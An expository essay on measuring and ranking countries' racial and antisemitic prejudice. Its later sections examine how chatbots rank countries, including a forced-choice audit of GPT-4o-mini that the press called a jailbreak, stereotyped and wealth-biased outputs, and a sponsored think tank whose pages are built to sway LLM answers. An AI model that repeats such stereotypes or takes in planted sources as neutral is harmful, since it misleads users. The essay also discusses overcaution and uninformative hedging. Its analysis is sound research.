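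Country rankings on racial prejudice show a similar reversal when experiments on behaviour replace surveys. In a hiring experiment, researchers send employers pairs of made-up applications that are equally good but differ in a sign of race or ethnic origin, usually the name. If employers call back 20% of the white applicants and 10% of the others, the callback ratio is 2. This measure doesn't depend on anyone admitting prejudice, and the employers don't know that they are taking part.

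*Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian et al., 2019) pooled 97 hiring experiments, with more than 200,000 applications in nine countries in Europe and North America. France had the most discrimination, followed by Sweden. White applicants received nearly twice as many callbacks as non-white applicants in the countries with the most discrimination, and about 25% more in those with the least. Differences between Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, the United States and Germany were smaller.

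On Fisher's map of racial tolerance, 22.7% of French people objected to neighbours of another race, so France does badly on both survey attitudes and hiring discrimination. Sweden and the United States were both below 5%, but Swedish employers discriminated more than American ones.

The survey records answers from the general population, while the experiment tests only the decisions of people who hire. A recruiter may reject an applicant with a foreign-sounding name because he expects poor Swedish or thinks his customers would object.

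German applicants usually send school reports and references with their first letter, and Quillian and colleagues suspect that this information makes employers less likely to rely on stereotypes. If so, Germany's low ratio may be due more to this custom than to employers' attitudes.

Callback ratios can also be hard to compare across countries. Suppose that employers' ratings of applications follow a bell curve in two countries, and that employers in both mark non-white applicants down by 0.3 standard deviations. In the first country, employers call back 50% of white applicants and therefore 38% of non-white ones, a ratio of 1.3. In the second, jobs are scarce, so employers call back only 10% of white applicants and 5.7% of non-white ones, a ratio of 1.8. The second country looks much more discriminatory, although employers in both are equally biased.

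The order can also change over time. *Trends in Racial and Ethnic Discrimination in Hiring in Six Western Countries* (Quillian and John Lee, 2023) analysed 90 studies and found that discrimination had declined in France, from very high to high, and had grown in the Netherlands. A ranking that compares old French experiments with recent Dutch ones would overstate the difference between the two countries today.

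### Which findings hold on every measure

The six countries in the antisemitism table make 15 pairs, and only three clearly keep the same order in all four columns: Hungary above Latvia, Hungary above Spain, and France above Sweden. Hungary's place above Spain depends on five incidents against four, and France's place above Sweden depends on 74% against 73%. The gap between Hungary and Latvia is wider, at five incidents against none, but Hungary has about five times as many people, so this is weak evidence too. No pair has solid support from all four measures for calling one country "more antisemitic" than the other.

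The results are much steadier when the measure is only what the general public thinks of Jews. Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had low scores, and Greece, Hungary and Poland high ones, in the ADL's polls up to 2019, in Kovács and Fischer's survey and in Pew's. In the ADL's polls and Kovács and Fischer's survey, the gap between the two groups is typically 30 points or more, which is too large for any plausible difference in candour to explain. The order within each group is less steady, and Poland, Greece and Hungary have each had the highest score in at least one survey.

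The most consistent finding on race is that employers favour white applicants over equally qualified non-white ones. Quillian and colleagues found this in all nine countries they studied, including countries where fewer than one person in twenty tells a survey interviewer that they would mind a neighbour of another race.

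## How uncertain a country's rank is

Even on a single measure, a country's rank is less certain than its score. In ADL's latest survey of antisemitic attitudes, Sweden had the lowest score at 5%, while Norway, Canada and the Netherlands each had 8%. If the survey sampled 500 people in each country, the 95% margin of error on that difference is just over 3 points, so chance alone could explain why Sweden scored lower than the other three.

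A country's rank depends on other countries' scores as well as its own. Suppose ten countries score 41%, 42% and so on up to 50%. With 500 interviews, the country at 45% has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so an error within that margin could move it up or down by as many as four places. If the scores were ten points apart, the same error would not change its rank.

Each comparison can also show a difference that isn't real. The ADL covered 103 countries and territories, so each one's rank depends on 102 comparisons and the whole table on 5,253. If all 103 had the same level of prejudice, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about 260 statistically significant differences.

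Statisticians met this problem in league tables of schools and doctors. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) compared English schools on A-level results, adjusted for pupils' earlier exam results, and could not tell the two schools apart in about two-thirds of the possible pairs. They also examined 17 New York heart surgeons, ranked by death rates adjusted for how ill their patients were. The surgeon in second place had a rate of 1.54%, with a 95% interval from 0.56% to 3.34%, which includes the rates of the first 12 surgeons on the list. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could place only five of the 17 confidently in the upper or lower half. They recommend using rankings to pick out extreme cases for a closer look, not as verdicts.

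Countries can differ even when their ranks are uncertain. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter found substantial differences in live birth rates between 52 British clinics, but also great uncertainty about their ranks.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A confidence set for a rank is the range of positions that are compatible with the data. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build it from differences between scores:

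1. Take the difference between the country's score and every other country's score.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all the intervals are correct at once in 95% of samples.
3. Count the countries that are clearly above (*a*) and clearly below (*b*).
4. With *p* countries in the table, the rank lies between *a* + 1 and *p* − *b*.

Their example ranks five American areas by how well children from poorer families do as adults. Trenton is third. Linton is clearly above it and Albany clearly below, but the confidence intervals for the differences between Trenton and the other two areas, Gordon and Jordan, include zero. Trenton could therefore rank anywhere from second to fourth.

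The second step makes the intervals much wider than usual. A simple way to allow for 102 comparisons is to divide the 5% error rate by 102, which raises the multiplier in the margin from 1.96 to about 3.5. For two countries near 50% with 500 interviews each, the margin on the difference then grows from 6.2 points to 11. (Mogstad and colleagues' own calculation is somewhat less strict.)

The range of possible ranks can be wide even with large samples. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (*csranks*, 2024) applied the method to the 2018 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which requires each country to test at least 5,000 students. The United Kingdom came 13th of 37 countries, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have been in the true top five. Ranks were more certain at the ends of the table. For example, Colombia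 was last with about 95% confidence.

The OECD publishes a "range of ranks" for PISA, which it gets by resampling the data many times and ranking the countries each time. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had suggested a similar method. Mogstad and colleagues show that such ranges can miss the true rank too often when countries have similar scores. This happens because resampling starts from the observed gaps between scores, some of which are due to chance.

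Rankings based on surveys can include a range for each country's rank. The World Happiness Report, for example, ranks countries by how people rate their lives and calculates a 95% interval for each rank.

These ranges allow only for sampling error. On Fisher's map of racial tolerance, Hong Kong and Bangladesh were about 20 points above Jordan, so a confidence set would have put them firmly in the top two places, even though both figures were wrong because of swapped codes. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter write that "no amount of fancy statistical footwork" makes up for unsuitable data.

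### A rule for judging a gap

The order of two countries is safe only if comparability error and sampling error together could not plausibly have produced the gap between them:

observed gap > *M* + *B*.

*M* is the sampling margin of the difference, and *B* is the largest bias in the difference that one thinks plausible. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people,

*M* = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

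The table applies the rule to the ADL's three highest scores in Western Europe, which Rosenberg lists, assuming 500 interviews in each country and simple random sampling.

| Comparison | Gap | Sampling margin | Bias needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus (58%) and Greece (50%) | 8 points | 6.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Greece (50%) and Belgium (30%) | 20 points | 5.9 points | 14.1 points |

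Cyprus's lead over Greece is larger than chance would normally produce, but a bias of 2 percentage points would undo it. A bias of that size would arise if ten of 500 Cypriot respondents reached the index's cut-off because of a translation or a habit of agreeing with survey statements. The gap between Greece and Belgium would remain with a bias of up to 14 points.

Checking whether the two countries' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating the margin of error of the difference. Cyprus's interval runs from 53.7% to 62.3% and Greece's from 45.6% to 54.4%. The 8-point gap exceeds its 6.2-point margin of error, even though the intervals overlap, which people often take to mean that the difference could be chance.

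Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus tops EU ranking for antisemitic attitudes* (2026) puts this lead in its headline and gives no margin of error. The article names Greece and Belgium as the next two countries, but they rank second and third only within Western Europe. The highest scores in Eastern Europe were 62% in Russia and 57% in both Bosnia and Montenegro, none of which is in the EU. An eastern EU member could therefore have scored as high as 57%, which would cut Cyprus's lead to one point.

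The assumption of 500 interviews is reasonable but not certain. The ADL's release gives that figure for "the vast majority of countries" and 1,000 for the others, but doesn't list which countries are in each group. Field's *Belief in anti-Semitic tropes and attitudes to Israel* gives 999 for the United Kingdom. With 1,000 interviews each in Cyprus and Greece, the margin would fall to 4.4 points, and it would take a bias of more than 3.6 points to bring the gap between them within that margin. Even with unlimited interviews, a bias of 8 points would eliminate the gap.

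Simple random sampling is the more doubtful assumption. Pollsters weight their data to match the population, and some sample people in clusters. These steps multiply the variance of an estimate by a factor called the design effect. In a German telephone survey of 1,008 people by Pew Research Center (2024), the design effect was 2.13, so the sample was only as informative as 473 people drawn at random, and the margin of error was 4.5 points instead of 3.1.

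The ADL's published margin of 4.4 points for 500 interviews is exactly what simple random sampling would give, so it seems to leave out the effect of weighting. With Pew's German design effect, the margin on the difference between Cyprus and Greece would be 9 points, which is larger than the gap between them. With any design effect above about 1.7, sampling error alone could explain that gap. The gap between Greece and Belgium would remain even with a bias of 11 points.

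### Where a bound on the bias can come from

Nobody can look up the largest plausible bias, so an analyst has to argue for a figure.

Disagreement between surveys is one guide to how uncertain a country's rank is. The ADL's polls from 2014 to 2019 put Greece 27 points above Hungary, while Kovács and Fischer's survey put it only 6 points above. If both surveys had measured the same thing at the same time, at least one of them would have had the gap wrong by 10 points or more. Some of the 21-point discrepancy may not be error, because the two indices cover different things and Greek opinion may have changed.

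Agreement between two surveys is weaker evidence, since they can share a bias. Agreement between repeats of the same survey is weaker still. An ADL report on Greece gives scores of 69% in 2014 and 67% in 2015, but any bias in the ADL's method would have affected both polls.

Language experiments can also suggest how large the bias is, though their results need converting into percentage points. When Zavala-Rojas questioned bilingual people in the Netherlands twice, their average satisfaction with the economy and government differed between languages by about an eighth of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that shift would move a score of 50% to 55%. A bias of 5 points would undo Cyprus's lead over Greece but not Greece's over Belgium.

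Her questions were about politics, so this figure is only a rough guide to prejudice. It may also be too large for Cyprus and Greece, where most interviews were presumably in Greek.

Alignment adjusts country averages for unequal intercepts. For each pair of countries, the amount by which the adjustment changes the gap between their averages is an estimate of the bias in the unadjusted gap.

That estimate leaves out any bias that all the items share. In the invented example of countries C and D, a habit of agreeing with hostile statements raised an index by 13 points. The gap between Greece and Belgium is slightly larger than that, but it would be smaller than the combined bias if translation added 5 points in the same direction. Adding the worst cases is cautious, because separate biases sometimes cancel out. An analyst who doesn't want to defend one bound can instead publish the last column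 of the table above and let readers judge whether a bias of 1.8 or 14.1 points is plausible.

### From a ranking to tiers

A tier is a group of countries that the data cannot rank against one another but can separate from other groups. To form tiers with the gap rule, one cuts the list only where every country above the cut is safely ahead of every country below it. With a bound of 5 points on the bias and 500 interviews per country, nine countries from the ADL's survey fall into three tiers.

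| Tier | Countries and scores |
|---|---|
| High | Greece 50%, Chile 45%, Guatemala 44%, Peru 43% |
| Middle | Belgium 30% |
| Low | Norway 8%, Canada 8%, the Netherlands 8%, Sweden 5% |

Peru and Belgium exceed the required gap by the least. They are 13 points apart, and the rule requires 10.9 (a margin of 5.9 plus a bias bound of 5). If the bias bound were 10 points, the required gap would be 15.9 and the top two tiers would merge.

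Tiers are not always this clear. Cyprus, at 58%, is safely ahead of Chile, Guatemala and Peru but not of Greece, and Greece is not safely ahead of Chile. Cyprus would therefore fit neither in the high tier nor above it. This would happen constantly in the full table, where 103 scores lie between 5% and 97% and neighbouring scores are on average less than a point apart.

Ranges of ranks get around the problem. The analyst follows the four steps for a confidence set but counts a country as clearly above or below only if the gap passes the rule. Among the ten countries, with the highest score ranked first, this gives:

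- Cyprus: 1st or 2nd
- Greece: 1st to 5th
- Chile, Guatemala and Peru: 2nd to 5th
- Belgium: 6th
- Norway, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden: 7th to 10th

*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) uses the same logic to rank societies by welfare. It ranks one society above another only if the confidence band for the difference in their welfare stays above zero at every value it considers for a parameter of the welfare measure.

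Belgium's exact rank is less certain than it looks, because these ranges use the ordinary margin for comparing a single pair of countries. Allowing for nine comparisons per country raises the gap needed to tell Peru and Belgium apart to a little over 13 points, which is more than the gap between them.

Using the same bound for every pair of countries is also crude. Belgium and the Netherlands share a language and a border, so a comparison between them probably needs a smaller allowance for bias than one between Greece and Guatemala. The allowance should also be smaller near the ends of the scale. A shift of an eighth of a standard deviation moves a score of 50% by 5 points, but a score of 5% by only about 1 point. Even with that smaller allowance, Sweden's 3-point difference from Norway fails the rule.

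## What AI assistants do when asked to rank countries

Someone who wants to know which countries are most prejudiced can ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT instead of reading the surveys. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The chatbot can produce a full ranking in seconds, even where the data would support only sorting countries into a few tiers.

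### Twenty million forced choices

*The silicon gaze*, published in January 2026, reports the largest test of how a chatbot ranks places. Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. Each question named two places and asked, for example, which one was safer or had smarter people. The researchers wrote 311 such comparisons and used them on 197 countries, American and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. About 12 million of the questions were about countries.

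A standing instruction required the model to reply with only the name of the place and included the sentence "You have to pick one." This is a forced-choice prompt, which requires a model to pick one option without qualifying its answer.

The researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, because early tests had shown that on some questions the model always picked whichever country came first. For each pair, a country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and scored zero if the answers were split. A country that won 100 of its 196 pairings, lost 60 and split 36 would score 40.

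When the researchers repeated a question, the model gave the same answer 97% of the time. That sounds like firm knowledge, but they had also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.1. Suppose that a model gives Germany a probability of 60% and Brazil 40%. At a temperature of 1, it names Germany 60% of the time. At 0.1, the software raises the ratio of the two probabilities to the tenth power:

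(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58.

The model then names Germany about 98% of the time, and two answers in a row agree about 97% of the time. If the repeat test used the same setting, a mild leaning would be enough to produce the result. As with repeated surveys, agreement doesn't show that an answer is right.

The model's choices were also not transitive, meaning it could pick A over B and B over C, but then C over A. Kerche and colleagues found this in every model they tested, so they had to ask about every pair instead of inferring some answers from others. A ranking based on survey percentages can't contain such a loop, so the model can't have taken all its answers from one set of figures. Some loops may be harmless, since a small change can reverse the choice between two nearly equal countries. But in a loop of three, each country has one win and one loss, so the scoring makes them equal even though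 the model chose one in every pair.

About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. Some replies were "Neither" or an apology, and one question about whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi got the answer "Japan".

| Ties and refusals | Topics |
|---|---|
| Most frequent | Stupidity, ugliness, laziness, stinginess, religion, sexual behaviour |
| Least frequent | Safety, work–life balance, corruption, political stability |

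Kerche and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. Raters would presumably mark down an answer that calls a nation ugly, but not one that calls it unsafe. Another possible reason is that published indices exist for safety and corruption but not for stinginess. The 16% figure isn't enough to explain the pattern, because it combines refusals with split answers, and a model can split its answers just because it tends to pick whichever country is named first.

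### Wealth, coverage and racism

ChatGPT tended to choose richer places. Kerche and Graham (2026) report in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* that it picked the United States, western Europe and parts of East Asia as "smarter", "happier" or "more innovative", while much of Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia and Latin America ranked near the bottom. Chad was last for "smarter". Kerche and colleagues attribute such results to five overlapping biases.

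| Bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have far more text about them, especially in English | France first and sub-Saharan Africa near the bottom for bread |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries at the top for "smarter" |
| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one familiar story | Iran first for poetry, probably because of Rumi and Hafez |
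| Trope | Mild stereotypes pass through safety training | North Korea as the stingiest country |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something vague | Start-up funding for "entrepreneurial spirit" |

The table is an interpretation of maps, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not correlate their rankings with income or any other statistic, or test which bias produced which result. They also avoid calling rankings correct or incorrect, which is reasonable for a ranking of "better vibes" but leaves open how much of the safety ranking, for instance, reflects real differences in crime.

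The paper's country maps cover traits such as intelligence and stinginess, not racism, but the press reported the model's racism ratings for places within the UK. According to Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'*, the model rated Burnley, Bradford and Belfast the most racist and Paignton, Swansea and Farnborough the least. In London it picked out Tottenham and Finchley. Mark Graham told *The Telegraph* that the results were "stacked against places that are poorer" and have larger ethnic minority populations.

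The model may associate a town with racism because many texts mention the two together. Burnley and Bradford had riots along racial lines in 2001, and Belfast had anti-immigrant disorder in 2024, all of which generated many such texts. But much of this text describes people suffering racism or campaigning against it, so places that document racism well may look worse, as they do in hate crime counts.

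Wealthy countries tend to get favourable ratings, but rich English-speaking countries also publish a great deal about their own racism, which could make them look more prejudiced. An assistant might therefore rate the United States as very racist or very tolerant, depending on which influence was stronger, and neither rating would measure American attitudes.

News coverage made the rankings look more exact than they are. Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026) reported that only 12 of 91 American cities were "smellier" than Chicago. That figure is based on thousands of one-word choices, which left ties throughout the table, and was given without a range of ranks.

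### Whether people use chatbots this way

OpenAI told Axios that research based on "forced-choice prompts and older models" doesn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. It told *The Telegraph* much the same, adding that the latest ChatGPT has more safeguards.

Kerche and colleagues concede that forced choice suppresses nuance and can hide the effect of measures against bias, and that rankings may shift as OpenAI updates its models. When they asked ChatGPT on its website, as an ordinary user would, for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several possible criteria and countries that do well on each. Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People* likewise notes that ChatGPT usually won't give a straight answer to a question that invites an insult.

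But the long answer still showed some of the pattern in the forced choices. All the countries it listed were rich, and most were Western. Someone who asks for "the best country" is told that it depends on the criteria, then given much the same countries that the one-word answers favoured. Hedging can make an answer sound less confident without changing which countries it lists.

Forced choice is less artificial than OpenAI suggests. The researchers' instruction was one that any developer might write for a quiz or travel app, though Gizmodo calls their method a jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards. Users also type requests such as "just give me one name". The audit is good evidence of what GPT-4o-mini did under that instruction, but weak evidence of how often people receive such answers.

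A model told to pick one country has to name either Chad or Laos even if it has no basis for choosing between them. Its answer then counts as a preference, much as undecided Bangladeshis were probably counted as tolerant in 2002.

The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because it cost a twentieth as much as the larger GPT-4o. The two models' choices differed by 3%, but the researchers compared them on only one question, about which country is friendlier to LGBTQ+ people. Models may agree less on topics with fewer published figures.

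### Other models and languages

Earlier studies had found a similar bias towards wealthy places. Kerche and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Rohin Manvi and colleagues asked models about specific locations. The models answered factual questions less accurately for poorer places. On subjective questions, such as how likeable or intelligent the residents were, they rated richer places higher, although Manvi and colleagues had expected the answers to be random. WorldBench, another 2024 project, found that models recalled facts less accurately for poorer countries, especially those in sub-Saharan Africa. A model that gets a country's basic statistics wrong is likely to get its survey results wrong as well.

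Models' answers can also depend on the language of the question, as research cited by Kerche and colleagues found for border disputes. A 2025 study by Mikhail Salnikov and colleagues found that models' accounts of historical events tended to align with particular national narratives. Kerche and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their results don't show whether a user writing in Hindi or Arabic would get the same ranking. Translating the word "race" would cause the same problem here as in a questionnaire.

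More recent models have done poorly on a related test. Companies often attach a user's location to a conversation so that a question about the weather gets a local answer. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, checked whether the location also appears in answers where it is irrelevant. They paired each of 100 open-ended requests unrelated to geography, such as writing a metaphor about time, with each of 193 countries as the user's location. They supplied the location in a short user profile, in the system prompt (the background instructions that a user doesn't normally see), or in both.

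| Share of answers that mentioned the user's country | Profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |

Without a location, the share was at most 0.04%. When the user was in Kiribati, another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati". The placeholder "Unknown" also affected Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, which wrote about "the kingdom of Unknown".

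Col and Chan tested for stray references to the user's country, not for prejudice or rankings. Their test still gives a reason to check whether users in Budapest and Stockholm who ask for the most antisemitic countries get different lists because of where they live. Col and Chan's method could not detect that because they counted explicit mentions of the user's country, so an answer that moved Hungary down the list without saying so would have passed.

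A direct test would ask current models, in several languages, an open question about prejudice and record which countries appear in each answer, in what order, and with what evidence. Researchers would need to repeat the question because one answer may not be typical. With 100 answers per model and language, they could estimate the share that name a single "most racist" country to within about 10 percentage points. Repeating the test with different user locations would show whether location changes the list.

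### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published rules on how their models should handle uncertain and contested questions. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rank the possible results of an answer from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

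By this ordering, a refusal is better than a wrong guess but worse than a correct answer with caveats. "Jordan" would be a poor reply to "Which country is the most racist?", because no survey has established that. It would be a correct reply to the narrower question of which country on Fisher's 2013 map, after correcting the two swapped files, had the highest share of people objecting to neighbours of another race.

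On contested topics, the Model Spec asks models to be objective and give each position attention in proportion to the evidence for it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, to give balanced information where reasonable people disagree, and to state clear facts plainly, even unwelcome ones. It also treats excessive caution, such as refusing a reasonable request because of unlikely harms or adding caveats that nobody needs, as a real drawback.

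Both documents tie a model's confidence to the evidence, but in the audit, refusals and ties seemed to depend more on how insulting a question was. Asking whether Greeks or Swedes hold more antisemitic views sounds offensive, but Greeks do in several surveys, by a gap too large to be explained by measurement differences. The question of which of two countries has the better work–life balance offends nobody, yet the answer may depend entirely on the definition. A model trained mainly to avoid giving offence would therefore tend to hold back on some questions it could answer and answer others too confidently.

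GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, so the audit can't show how well newer models follow these rules.

### What a web search brings in

Many assistants now search the web before they answer and base their replies on some of the results, so they can repeat errors in those pages. A search for "most racist countries" could return Croatia Week's article, which still puts Hong Kong first with the old, wrong figure. If several pages copied the same wrong figure, they would look like independent confirmation.

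A search can also improve an answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims, including a fake picture involving Ryanair and a video of the Green Party with a misleading caption. The chatbots that first got these two wrong answered correctly after Full Fact published its checks. But a correction helps only if the search finds it. The Hong Kong correction has been online for more than a decade, alongside pages that don't reflect it.

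Some organisations publish pages with chatbots in mind. The Hanover Institute's *Two National Counts of Antisemitism Differ Fivefold. What Explains the Gap?* (2026) compares the FBI's and the ADL's counts for 2024. The page looks like a think tank's report, with key findings, a section on method and a list of sources, and a note at the foot names the sponsor. Piro, a New York media company, distributes the material for Havas Media Germany, which acts for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro filed the page with the US Justice Department on 7 August 2026 under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to disclose attempts to influence the American public for a foreign government.

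Piro's filings list two work orders, for $900,000 and $100,000, according to The Jerusalem Post. The filings don't show how much of the money Israel paid or how much went to the Hanover Institute. The institute describes itself as government-funded and says this is why it doesn't call itself independent or neutral.

Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* takes a harsher view. It reports that the institute published more than 100 unsigned articles in just over a week, many with titles phrased like questions to a chatbot, and that Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs [large language models] evaluate credibility". Alice Lee of NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, told the site that LLMs favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which these articles have.

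The page on antisemitism counts is mostly accurate. It explains why the FBI's and the ADL's totals differ, reports the criticism that the ADL's definition is too broad, and notes that a change of method added 1,350 incidents to the ADL's 2023 total. Its main conclusion, that the two organisations nearly agree on physical assault, is weaker because it compares 178 victims counted by the FBI with 196 incidents counted by the ADL. The page itself mentions at least 250 victims in those 196 incidents, so the ADL's victim count is at least 40% higher than the FBI's, not 10%. An assistant that summarised the page's key findings would repeat the 10% figure.

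The page could also mislead an assistant that uses dates to judge which source came first. It is dated 30 June 2026, with an update on 6 August, but Responsible Statecraft reports that the institute only began publishing on 6 August.

Reports differ on how often chatbots use this material. The Jerusalem Post says that Politico found ChatGPT citing the institute on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) attributes that finding to Piro's own tests, which would be weaker evidence because Piro sells the service. When The Jerusalem Post asked chatbots whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral, Perplexity, a search-based assistant, relied heavily on the institute, while Claude and Gemini did not cite it. Midlane's outlet, Novara Media, put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and none of them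 used it.

These findings can all be correct, because search results change from day to day and small differences in wording can bring up different pages. The risk is probably greatest for questions that few careful pages address. For example, a search for the FBI's total will usually bring up the FBI's own page, but someone who searches for why two counts of antisemitism differ may find mainly pages by people with a stake in the answer.

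## How an assistant can answer without refusing or overstating

Suppose an assistant finds the ADL's latest scores for antisemitic attitudes, which are 50% for Greece, 8% for Norway and 5% for Sweden. The scores support saying that such attitudes are more common in Greece than in Sweden, but not that they are more common in Norway than in Sweden.

An assistant refuses if it withholds something the data show, such as the difference between Greece and Sweden, and overstates if it claims more than they show. It might rank countries without enough evidence, as in "Norway is more antisemitic than Sweden", or treat a survey measure as prejudice itself. "Jordan is the most racist country" makes the second mistake, because the data show only that Jordan had the highest share of people who objected to one kind of neighbour.

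A third failure is adding a generic caveat that looks honest but doesn't help the reader judge the answer. "Surveys have limitations, and racism is complex" is true, but it would be equally true of any answer about racism. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's answers are right. If it adds the same caveat to all of them, an answer with the caveat still has a 70% chance of being right. If it instead adds a caveat to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, an answer with the caveat is right 23% of the time and an answer without it 91% of the time.

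Chatbots' standard notice that AI can make mistakes is a caveat of this kind. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with fuller warnings about using chatbots for health information. The study randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only the notice, and the other four clicked through cards about specific risks before seeing the same example conversations. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the notice. Part of that difference may be due to the time people spent on the cards, but cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

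The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Someone reading a country ranking also needs to know which comparisons to trust, which is more useful than trusting all of them a little less. Naming the specific problem seems to help. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* cites a meta-analysis of memory experiments in which warnings that identified the misleading details reduced errors more than general warnings did.

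### How people react to ranges and vague warnings

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number on seven-point scales.

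| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 |
| Number and vague statement | 5.82 | 3.51 |

The range lowered trust slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, while the vague statement lowered it by a full point. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague statement by 0.55. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

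One of the experiments used a topic closer to prejudice, net migration from the EU to Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but they reacted to the range in much the same way. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers of a live article rated its unemployment figure of 3.9%. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it.

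Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number and left trust in its source unchanged, whereas a vague statement of uncertainty could lower both. This result doesn't depend on the countries' scores being comparable, because the researchers compared groups assigned at random within each country.

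Some people distrust an answer given as a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Readers also need help interpreting a range. In another of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people judged a number about equally uncertain whether its range was half or twice the original width. Without context, they couldn't tell whether the range was wide or narrow. An answer that gives Cyprus 58% and Russia 62%, each "plus or minus 4 points", should therefore add that the two are too close to rank, because most readers won't work that out from the ranges.

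These experiments dealt with what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the number itself, such as a margin of error. Comparability error is mostly indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind the number. The closest test of indirect uncertainty is *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). In two experiments, 2,140 Americans saw a graphic on how well eye protection prevents the spread of COVID-19. People who read that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than people who read nothing about its quality. People who read that the quality was high reacted no differently from that comparison group.

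People assume evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise. If they do the same with surveys, they will take a figure like "Jordan, 51%" with no caveats as a sound measurement of racism.

An assistant can sometimes say how large a bias between the surveys would have to be to undo the result. "Cyprus is ahead of Greece, but a bias of 2 points would make the gap small enough to be due to chance" is more precise than "the surveys may not be comparable". None of these experiments tested a statement like this, so its effect on trust is unknown.

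### Declining to rank

The best argument for declining to rank countries is that a bad ranking does lasting harm. Hong Kong still appears first on some lists more than a decade after the *Washington Post* corrected its figure. Even the OSCE's human rights office, which collects hate crime data from governments, warns against ranking countries by that data. If nobody can know which country is the most racist, an assistant is being accurate when it declines to name one.

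One objection to refusing to rank countries is that it usually means withholding comparisons that the data support. Another is that the user will probably look elsewhere and may find a worse answer.

People also dislike refusals more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's replies to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, the system refused zero, two or four questions and answered half of the rest correctly. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. Refusing some questions did not lead people to judge the system's other answers as more accurate.

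| Satisfaction with refusals (1–5) | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
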